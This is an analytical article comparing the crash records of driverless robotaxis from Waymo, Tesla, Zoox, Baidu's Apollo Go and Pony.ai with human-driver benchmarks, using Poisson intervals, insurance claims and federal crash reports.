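Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies much less between cities (from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles) than the human benchmark does (from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco). Waymo's percentage reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on the benchmark. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, though its rates in the two cities are fairly similar.

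Waymo has probably also revised the human benchmark between editions. Its cars drove 11.6 million more miles in Phoenix between March and June, which should have raised the number of serious crashes that the benchmark predicts there, but that number stayed at about 9.5. A change of a point or two in the headline percentage may therefore be due entirely to revisions in the human data.

Waymo's own counts are easier to follow over time. Its June totals include 27 more injury crashes than its March totals, over about 51 million more miles. That is 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. At the earlier rate there would have been about 36 crashes. The drop could be chance, and some injuries may come to light after Waymo publishes its figures.

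### How certain is the figure for serious crashes?

Through March 2026, Waymo had 47 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 94%. That works out to about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones, based on the rates and percentages on the hub.

Three is a small number, and another fleet with exactly the same underlying risk might by luck have had one or six. The usual way to allow for this is to treat the count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events turn up in a fixed amount of exposure. The exact 95% interval then has two limits:

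- If the true average were 8.8 crashes over this distance, a count of three or fewer would come up only 2.5% of the time. Any higher average is hard to reconcile with the data.
- If the true average were 0.6, a count of three or more would come up only 2.5% of the time, which rules out lower averages in the same way.

If the benchmark of 50 is treated as exact, Waymo's cars have between about 83% (8.8 crashes) and 99% (0.6 crashes) fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. Waymo uses a related method that also allows for chance in the human count. This makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of only three crashes.

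By June the benchmark predicted about 58 serious crashes, and Waymo's count was still three. The same calculation gives an interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. The interval for injury crashes is much narrower, 79% to 85%, because there were 183 of them.

Statistical intervals don't account for missing records. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and until it gets one, it marks the crash "unknown" and leaves it out of the count. The most recent crashes are the most likely to lack a report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the total would double to six and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still large.

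### The record since 2023

In December 2023, after a little over seven million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) announced its first large comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers. It reported 85% fewer injury crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes. The figures came from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which covered Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to the end of October 2023.

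The 85% reduction is based on very few crashes. Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. Over 7.14 million miles, that is three crashes, compared with 20 expected at the human rate. One more injury crash would lower the 85% to 80%. The version of the paper that later researchers cite gives 80% and 55%.

Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counted crashes through the end of 2024. In 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 13 crashes that set off an air bag. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) then extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types, which the hub still uses.

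In March 2026, Waymo (2026) released the figures to the end of 2025. It said that its cars, driving four million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This estimate is consistent with the crash rates, since human drivers would have nearly one such crash a week over that distance and Waymo's own rate is close to zero.

| Data to | Rider-only miles | Any injury | Air bag in any vehicle | Serious injury or worse |
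|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 85% fewer, later 80% | – | – |
| December 2024, Phoenix and San Francisco | 44 million | – | 83% fewer | – |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% fewer | 83% fewer | 92% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The injury figure has barely changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold and Waymo has entered new cities and changed its software many times. Each edition pools all of Waymo's rider-only miles across software versions, so a recent deterioration would show up only gradually. But the fleet drove more than a third of its total distance in the first half of 2026, so a sharp rise in injuries during those months would have noticeably raised the average.

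The serious-crash figure has improved from 92% to 95% because the fleet has driven another 100 million miles without adding to the count of serious crashes. At the benchmark rates of the time, the earlier 92% also corresponds to about three crashes.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction differs greatly by type of crash. These are the injury crashes to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected from human rate | Waymo | Difference |
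|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those the benchmark predicts. A driver can avoid hitting the car ahead by keeping a gap and braking in time, but whether they get hit from behind is mostly up to the driver behind. Each two-car crash of this kind has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so a fleet that never hit the car ahead, but got hit from behind as often as everyone else, would have about half the usual number of front-to-rear crashes, and Waymo has 48% fewer.

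Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, distinguished between crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and those in which it was hit from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at crashes serious enough for a police report, up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but this second estimate is based on 13 crashes and is also consistent with no difference.

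Air bag deployments fit the same explanation. Through June 2026, an air bag went off in at least one vehicle in about 80 Waymo crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. Frontal air bags respond to a blow from the front, so when one car runs into the back of another, any air bags that inflate are usually in the rear car.

Some people suspect that robotaxis contribute to these collisions by braking or stopping unexpectedly. The hub's data don't show whether this is true, but they include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, so the 48% already includes any harm from such stops.

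In intersection crashes too, one driver has usually made the decisive mistake, by running a light, failing to give way or misjudging a gap. If Waymo's cars avoided only their own mistakes, their intersection crashes should also fall by about half. The fall was 96%, so they also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would have started. A car that detects someone approaching a red light too fast can wait or brake, whereas a car in a queue has nowhere to go when the driver behind fails to stop.

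Waymo has some evidence for this from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one driver or the other with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this test itself, on reconstructed crashes, but the second result is consistent with the crash counts.

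Jang's separate study of the federal file compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. It also shows that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes are typical of drunk, sleepy or speeding drivers.

### A check by the insurers' institute

To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo added an estimate of them to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi total. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which the automation was not driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car.

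That left 736 crashes. The three researchers read the narrative of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors and company logos. Two of the three had to agree, and if they did not, all three discussed the crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver in the car.

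Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, making Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower. The human total includes a lot of driving in Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little by then, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the 68% figure by only about one percentage point.

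In 28 of these 64 crashes, the Waymo was standing still beforehand. The researchers thought it was or might have been the main contributor in ten. The study's method and judgements were independent, but its mileage figures and crash narratives came from Waymo.

The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

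The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo's hub uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because they used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars work. For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction raises Teoh and colleagues' figures to about 1.96 and 2.5, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49.

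So the choice of streets matters greatly in San Francisco, though Waymo comes out ahead with either benchmark. Teoh and colleagues' injury rates there imply 76% fewer crashes, compared with the hub's 90%. (Some of that advantage arises because nearly half the driverless Waymos in their 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk.)

Waymo's record with cyclists is harder to judge. Teoh and colleagues counted only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The hub's 86% reduction is based on nine crashes over a much longer distance, but it also compares Waymo with a much higher human crash rate.

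### What insurance claims add

Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using third-party liability claims instead of police reports. In these claims, someone other than the insured demands payment for damage or injury. The human benchmark came from insurance claims calibrated by zip code to the areas where Waymo drives. An initial study covering 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims for Waymo than for human drivers, and no injury claims.

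The larger study covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over those miles. Swiss Re used two benchmarks. One covered all human-driven vehicles, and the other covered only model years 2018 to 2021, because newer cars often brake automatically or warn their drivers of danger.

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Against all human-driven vehicles | Against newer vehicles |
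|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second benchmark includes only newer cars, because Waymo's vehicles are newer than the average American car, and a new car with a human driver would also do better than average. Waymo's advantage is only two percentage points smaller on this benchmark, so the age of its vehicles explains little of it.

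The injury result is still imprecise because it rests on two claims. A 92% reduction means that the benchmark predicted about 25. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. The count may also not be final, because claims can arrive long after a crash.

Liability claims cover a narrower set of crashes than the hub, which includes crashes regardless of fault. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo will normally have no good claim against Waymo, so the claims data should omit many of the front-to-rear crashes that dominate the hub's injury count. The low number of claims is therefore evidence mainly about crashes for which Waymo might have to pay, which makes it a useful complement to the hub.

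### The most serious crashes

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. The first of these crashes happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a driver travelling at very high speed hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a person in another car and injured several others.

The second happened that September in Tempe, next to Phoenix. Police said at the time that a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed to make a turn, and that another car then struck the rider and its driver fled. In both cases someone behind the Waymo failed to stop, which is the kind of collision its software can do least to prevent.

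The rates on the hub imply two serious or fatal crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. One crash in each city should be a fatal one, which leaves one other crash in San Francisco. Yet Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes before 2025 for which Waymo itself had reported an alleged serious injury to NHTSA. At least one of them must be missing from the hub's count, perhaps because the police recorded a lesser injury or because Waymo could not obtain the police report.

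Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough. A rough calculation supports that. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about one human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, about six would have been in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. Waymo's total was two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

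The most publicised crashes are not always the most severe. A Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 prompted a federal investigation, but the child's injuries were minor, so the crash belongs in the any-injury category. A Waymo crash in Phoenix in November 2026 reportedly put three people in hospital, but it is not in the hub's data, which end in June. Waymo's definition of a serious crash requires the police to have recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, so hospital treatment alone would not qualify.

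## What do the records of Tesla and Zoox show?

Tesla's driverless cars had covered just over three million miles by mid-October 2026, less than Waymo's cars drive in a week. Zoox has published too little data for a crash rate to be calculated. Tesla's crash reports still allow a rough comparison between the months when a safety monitor rode in every robotaxi and the months since.

### Tesla's service with monitors

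Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor on board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The fleet had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, according to Fortune (2026). Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is about one every 57,000 miles.

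The 700,000-mile total is uncertain. In late October Tesla gave a total of only 250,000 miles since launch, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. To reach 700,000, the fleet would have had to drive another 450,000 miles in the following five or six weeks. If it drove less than that, its crash rate was higher.

Fortune's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as human drivers is too high. It assumes one human crash every 500,000 miles, a figure that counts each crash once even if it involves several vehicles. The fairer rate is per vehicle, which is about one crash every 300,000 miles. The human figure also includes only crashes reported to the police, whereas Tesla has to report even minor scrapes.

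If the 22% share of police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found also applies to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be police-reportable. Human drivers in the areas they studied would also have had about three such crashes over 800,000 miles. Tesla's share may be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes just before the service opened, but "eight times" is still not a safe conclusion.

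Waymo's entries in the same federal file make a better comparison. Jang's figures give one crash every 180,000 driverless miles. Electrek calculated a higher rate, one every 98,600 miles, probably because its count included repeated filings and cars with a specialist on board. Tesla's monitored cars had a higher crash rate than either of these, although a monitor was ready to stop them. Electrek pointed out that there are no public data on how many crashes the monitors prevented.

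### Tesla's service without monitors

Tesla started removing the monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. By November, NHTSA had 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without, and dates the first of those without to May. Motorhead is a pseudonymous analyst and a critic of Tesla, but this count is consistent with a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* found that a monitor was present in all 17 crashes up to March 2026.

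| Cars | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 (estimate) | 14 | 57,000 |
| Tesla without a monitor, to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | 24 | About 80,000 |
| Waymo without a supervisor (Jang) | About 116 million | 648 | About 180,000 |

The driverless Teslas crashed less often per mile than the monitored ones, but chance could explain the difference. By the Poisson method used above for Waymo, the monitored cars' 14 crashes are consistent with a rate between one every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000, and the driverless cars' 24 crashes with a rate between one every 56,000 and one every 130,000. Tesla also added cities during 2026, and it may have had employees following some of the early driverless cars. The reports therefore don't show whether removing the monitors made crashes more or less frequent.

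Tesla's driverless mileage appears to have grown faster than its driverless crashes, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than mileage. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla had reported only 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September. If the fleet had driven half a million miles by the end of July, it had nine crashes over that distance and 15 over the next million and a half. The crash rate would then have roughly halved, though with so few crashes this too could be chance.

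The cars' median speed before the 43 crashes was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. The fastest car was travelling at 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which summarises an Electrek analysis.

The low speeds are weak evidence for AutoGuide's view that Tesla keeps its driverless cars on slow streets and in car parks. AutoGuide may be right, but a car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero when it is hit, even on a fast road. Waymo's cars also have many trivial collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

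Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the car, so these are not evidence about the automated driving system. Three of the five have happened since January 2026.

### The Cybercab's eight crashes

Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, NHTSA had published reports of eight Cybercab crashes. AutoGuide gives the fullest account. Its article was written with AI and then edited, but it agrees on the main points with UA.News and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

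| Place | Employee on board | Speed of Cybercab | What happened | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, August | Safety monitor | 5 mph | Drove into a large flooded pothole in a car park | None |
| Austin, September | None reported | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into its side | None |
| Austin, September | None reported | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind | None |
| Austin, September | None reported | Up to 3 mph | Drove over a concrete edge, across a pavement and down a kerb with a passenger inside | None |
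| Philadelphia, September | Test driver | 53 mph | Collided with a car on a highway | Unknown |
| Austin, September | Test driver | 5 mph | Collided with an SUV on a highway | Minor, hospital |
| Lehi, Utah, September | Test driver | 11 mph | Collided with an SUV at a junction | Minor, no hospital |
| Tampa, September | Test driver | Stopped | Collision with a car on a highway | None |

An employee was present in five of these eight crashes, although press reports describe four as supervised and four as driverless. The press reports follow NHTSA's two files. Tesla reported four crashes as Level 2 driver assistance, all involving test cars with steering wheels, and four as automated driving. One of the crashes reported as automated driving, in which the car hit a pothole, also had a monitor on board.

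In two of the three remaining crashes, another driver hit a stationary Cybercab. The third is more worrying because the car crossed a pavement where someone might have been standing, although it was moving at walking pace and nobody was hurt.

The 53 mph crash in Philadelphia may well have been the most violent, but little can be learned from it. Tesla withheld the narratives of all four test crashes, so outsiders cannot tell who was at fault or whether the test driver tried to intervene. They also cannot calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab, the new model, because Tesla has not published its mileage separately.

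### Zero injuries in 3.11 million miles

Tesla's claims about its driverless cars have become more specific. On 22 July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, claimed that they had driven 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. He said that in any reported incidents, others had hit a stationary Tesla. The website Live in the Future calculated that human drivers would have had a 35% chance of covering that distance without a crash. But the Teslas had been in several crashes, and "notable" has no fixed meaning, so the calculation doesn't really test the claim.

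In a safety report of 21 October, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide. The total excludes miles driven with a monitor on board and miles driven by Cybercab test cars.

The test starts with the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is their crash rate multiplied by the miles. If that expected number is *m*, the chance of seeing none at all is *e*⁻ᵐ. Waymo's hub provides human benchmarks for Austin:

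| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.25 | 10.1 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.5 | 59% |

If Tesla's count is right and the benchmark fits, luck cannot plausibly explain the absence of injury crashes. The same Poisson method puts Tesla's true rate at no more than about 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, at least 63% below the benchmark. Tesla's record doesn't show that it is safer than Waymo, whose cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have a 20% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury crash.

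The absence of serious crashes is almost no evidence of safety, because a fleet that drove as people do would probably also have had none over this distance. Tesla would need to drive about 59 million miles without a serious crash for that record to be equally good evidence.

The benchmark may not fit Tesla's cars, because Waymo built it for the Austin streets where its own cars drive. Tesla's miles come from several cities in Texas and Florida, most of which have no published benchmark. If Tesla keeps to slower streets, its cars should have fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, however well they drive. Loynds reports that Tesla's Cybercab service in Austin stopped at 11 p.m. before it moved to round-the-clock rides, so some of the miles may date from when the cars did not run during the riskiest part of the night.

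These differences would overturn the result for injuries only if the human rate on Tesla's routes were about 1.2 per million miles or lower, little more than a third of the Austin benchmark. Even the lowest benchmark among Waymo's five areas, in Phoenix, is 1.95. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes lowers the Austin benchmark to about 2.2, and the chance of no injuries at that rate is still only one in a thousand.

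Tesla's count is a bigger problem. Motorhead found one driverless crash in August or September that put somebody in hospital, which contradicts the claim of zero injuries. Motorhead may have made a mistake, perhaps by including the Cybercab test crash in Austin. Alternatively, Tesla may have left the crash out or learned of the injury only after publishing its report. In an earlier case, Tesla amended the report of a July 2025 crash five months later to add that someone had gone to hospital, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

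A single injury crash would not change the conclusion much. At the human rate, the chance of having one injury crash or none would still be only about 1 in 2,200, and the upper limit on Tesla's true rate would rise to 1.8 per million miles, 45% below the benchmark. Adding four or five injury crashes to the record later would matter much more. Air-bag deployments would be a useful check, because people seldom dispute whether an air bag went off. At the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, human drivers would have had about seven crashes with an air-bag deployment over the same distance.

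Tesla has fairly good evidence that its driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do, if its mileage and injury count are accurate. Outsiders have no independent source for the mileage.

### Zoox

Zoox's cars have no steering wheel or pedals, but federal safety standards assume a human driver who needs mirrors, windscreen wipers and a brake pedal. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight of these standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. This was the first exemption to let a company charge for rides in such a vehicle, though Zoox also needs permission from each state.

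It lasts until 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*. Zoox had previously given free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami.

In return, Zoox must report more than the Standing General Order requires. Its reports must cover software lockups and cars that stop where they should not and block traffic, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built robotaxis get official nod for paid operation in the US*. These reports could give NHTSA its first regular data on stoppages in an American robotaxi service. The agency can revoke the exemption if it finds systemic safety problems.

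Tesla runs the Cybercab without an exemption, having certified that the car meets every applicable federal standard. On the day commercial service began, NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for that certification. The agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. The audit covers the car's design and paperwork, so it won't show how well the Cybercab drives. Zoox's extra reporting conditions don't apply to the Cybercab as long as it runs without an exemption.

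New Atlas reports that Zoox has carried about half a million passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco, but gives its distance only as "hundreds of thousands of miles", which is too vague to turn a crash count into a rate. If the true figure were 500,000 miles, human drivers would be expected to have about two injury crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate for Waymo's five areas, with a 15% chance of having none. A record of no injuries, or of two or three, would therefore be weak evidence of whether Zoox drives better or worse than people.

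Zoox's recalls are more informative. In a software recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it with an update, usually without taking the cars off the road for long. Zoox issued at least four in 2025. The first, in March, dealt with sudden hard braking, after motorcyclists rear-ended two Zoox test cars.

Zoox issued two more recalls in May. One followed a crash in Las Vegas, where an empty Zoox car wrongly predicted what another car would do and collided with it. The other followed a crash in San Francisco, where a scooter rider hit an empty Zoox car and fell beside it, and the car then began to move again. It did not touch the rider a second time, but the danger was similar to that in the Cruise crash of 2023. In December Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because some had crossed the centre line near junctions or stopped in the way of oncoming traffic. Zoox found 62 such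 cases in about three months, none of which caused a crash.

The December recall revealed a driving fault that crash reports would have missed. But the number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that searches its own data carefully and reports what it finds will issue more recalls than one that doesn't do this.

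## What is known about safety in China and the Gulf?

China and the Gulf have no public crash database like the American one that covers Tesla and Zoox, so the evidence comes mostly from companies' own figures, filmed incidents and officials' decisions on permits. This evidence shows that Chinese companies' cars have driven a very long way with nobody on board to intervene, but outsiders cannot use it to calculate how often the cars hurt people.

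### How far Apollo Go has driven

Baidu publishes Apollo Go's cumulative distance with its quarterly results. It gave the first total below on an earnings call in November 2025 and the second in its annual results. The other two come from its results for the second and third quarters of 2026.

| Date | All autonomous km | Fully driverless km | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 240 million+ | 140 million+ | About 100 million |
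| February 2026 | 300 million+ | 190 million+ | About 110 million |
| Second-quarter results, 2026 | 350 million+ | 240 million+ | About 110 million |
| 31 October 2026 | 390 million+ | Not given | – |

The remaining distance, which may have had a supervisor on board, hardly grew, so nearly all the driving that Apollo Go added between November 2025 and the middle of 2026 was driverless. This fits Baidu's statement to investors on the call that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu, Chongqing, Wuhan, Haikou and Sanya already ran entirely without supervisors.

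If the pattern continued, Apollo Go's driverless total had reached about 280 million kilometres (174 million miles) by the end of October. The figure may be somewhat lower, because some of its Wuhan cars had safety drivers again in July. Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June. Baidu's figures come from its internal records, and the company cautions that they are unaudited.

When Baidu reports the distance its cars have driven, it regularly claims an "outstanding safety record". It used those words in November 2025, three months after one of its cars fell into a construction trench with a passenger inside, and again in November 2026, after the mass stoppage in Wuhan. Baidu has not said what standard a record must meet to be outstanding, so the claim can't be checked.

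### One air-bag deployment every 12 million kilometres

According to EVMagz, an electric-vehicle news site, Baidu did give one figure in early 2026, saying that air bags deployed on average once every 12 million kilometres, by its internal safety metrics. EVMagz is a second-hand source, and the figure's meaning depends heavily on Baidu's exact wording.

Twelve million kilometres is 7.46 million miles, so the rate is one divided by 7.46, or about 0.13 deployments per million miles. Waymo has two figures that might correspond to it:

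| Measure | Per million miles |
|---|---|
| Apollo Go, air-bag deployments, definition unclear | 0.13 |
| Waymo, an air bag in any vehicle in the crash | About 0.3 |
| Waymo, an air bag in the Waymo itself | About 0.05 |

Apollo Go's rate of air bag crashes is less than half of Waymo's if Baidu counts crashes in which any vehicle's air bag inflates, but nearly three times Waymo's if it counts only those in which an air bag inflates in its own car. The second reading is more likely, though still a guess. Baidu's cars can report their own air bags automatically, but Baidu would have to find out about another vehicle's from the police, an insurer or photographs.

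Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was to blame, so if Baidu left out crashes that other drivers caused, that alone would make its figure look better.

The distance the average covers is also uncertain. One deployment every 12 million kilometres makes 25 deployments over the 300 million kilometres that Baidu had reported by then, or 16 over the 190 million driverless kilometres. Some of the 25 would have happened with a supervisor on board, and supervisors may have prevented further deployments. Chance matters less than these questions of definition. A count of 25 is consistent with a true rate between one every 8 million kilometres and one every 19 million, by the Poisson method used above for Waymo.

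Even with a clear definition, air-bag deployments would be a poor measure of harm in cities full of pedestrians and electric scooters. A frontal air bag inflates when the car slows very suddenly, typically in a crash about as severe as hitting a wall at 15 to 25 km/h. If a two-tonne robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian, the car slows by less than 2 km/h, so its air bags will probably not inflate, however badly the pedestrian is hurt. A collision between two cars travelling at that speed may inflate several air bags and leave the occupants with only bruises.

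Waymo's separate injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists partly make up for this weakness, but Baidu has not published equivalent figures. No one has published a human air-bag rate for the parts of Wuhan or Shenzhen where Apollo Go drives, so Apollo Go's 0.13 might be far better than the local human rate or only a little better.

### "Without a single major casualty"

Fortune, which put Baidu on its 2025 list of companies that change the world, reported that Apollo Go had completed more than 200 million kilometres (124 million miles) "without a single major casualty". How good that record is depends on what counts as a major casualty.

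If the phrase means a death, the claim is fairly weak evidence. In the American data that Teoh and colleagues used, about one human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles driven. At that rate, the expected number over Apollo Go's 200 million kilometres is between two and three, and the chance of none is about 6%. Going by the totals above, only around half of that distance was driverless. For that half, the expected number is 1.4 and the chance of none is 25%.

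If the phrase also covers serious injuries, the record would be remarkable. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's five areas, drivers would have about 26 crashes involving a serious injury or death in 124 million miles, and chance could not explain a record of none. These American rates are only a rough guide to Chinese roads, but the two readings of the phrase imply such different safety records that a better benchmark would not reconcile them. Baidu could settle the matter by publishing how many people its cars have injured and how badly.

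### Pony.ai's insurance premiums

Pony.ai said in a November 2025 press release, *Pony.ai Lists on HKEX, Ushering in a New Era of Scaled Commercialization*, that its vehicles had driven more than 55 million kilometres. That is less than a quarter of Apollo Go's total at the time, and the figure includes both supervised and driverless driving. The company is not known to have published a crash rate.

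In a stock-exchange filing of 18 November 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, Pony.ai (2026) reported that the insurance premium for each of its newest robotaxis had fallen by 19% on renewal. This took the premium from about 50% of the cost of insuring a taxi with a human driver in 2025 to about 40%. Pony.ai attributes the fall to an improving safety record.

This is stronger evidence than a verbal description of safety, because an insurer that charges too little loses money, and the insurer has seen claims data that outsiders have not. But the premium is charged per car, and the risk of a crash grows with distance. At 40% of an ordinary taxi's premium, a robotaxi would cost 40% as much to insure per kilometre if it covered the same distance in a year, but 80% as much if it covered half the distance. The fleet's average distance per car is not public.

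The price reflects other things too. An insurer may offer a discount to win a fleet that it expects to grow, and the two policies may cover different losses. Premiums also include overheads, which don't fall when there are fewer crashes. The study by Waymo and Swiss Re avoided most of these problems by measuring claims per mile. Pony.ai and its insurer must have the claim and mileage figures for the Chinese fleet.

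The best-documented crash of a driverless Pony.ai car happened in California, and more is publicly known about it than about the company's entire driverless service in Guangzhou. In October 2021 a test car with nobody on board hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont, injuring no one. The company traced the crash to a software check that had wrongly detected a fault and shut down the ADS while the car was moving. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit, and in 2022 Pony.ai recalled the software in three vehicles.

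Even less safety data is publicly available for WeRide. The company announces permits, service areas and launches in detail, but it is not known to have published a crash rate or an air-bag figure for its driverless cars in China. During the 2026 freeze on permits, Reuters reported WeRide's assurance that its services in China were operating as normal. That shows the authorities had not stopped the cars, but it does not establish a good safety record.

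### Incidents that became public

Most known incidents came to light because somebody filmed them, and the main sources are press accounts from the time. In Wuhan in July 2024, an Apollo Go car struck a pedestrian. Baidu said the person had been crossing against the light and that the contact was slight. The crash drew wide attention because taxi drivers in the city were already protesting against the service.

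In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a woman fell into a deep construction trench in Chongqing. Residents reportedly helped her out with a ladder, and she was unhurt. Baidu counted Chongqing among its entirely driverless cities three months later, so there was probably no employee in the car.

Baidu does not appear to have published a cause. Some accounts mentioned barriers and warning signs at the site. If barriers stood across the car's path, the software failed to detect large objects or to act on them. If the barriers had a gap, the car had to detect that the road surface was missing, which is harder because there is no object to detect. An attentive safety driver would probably have braked in either case. A monitor in another seat might have helped less, since one was on board when a Tesla Cybercab drove into a flooded pothole in Austin.

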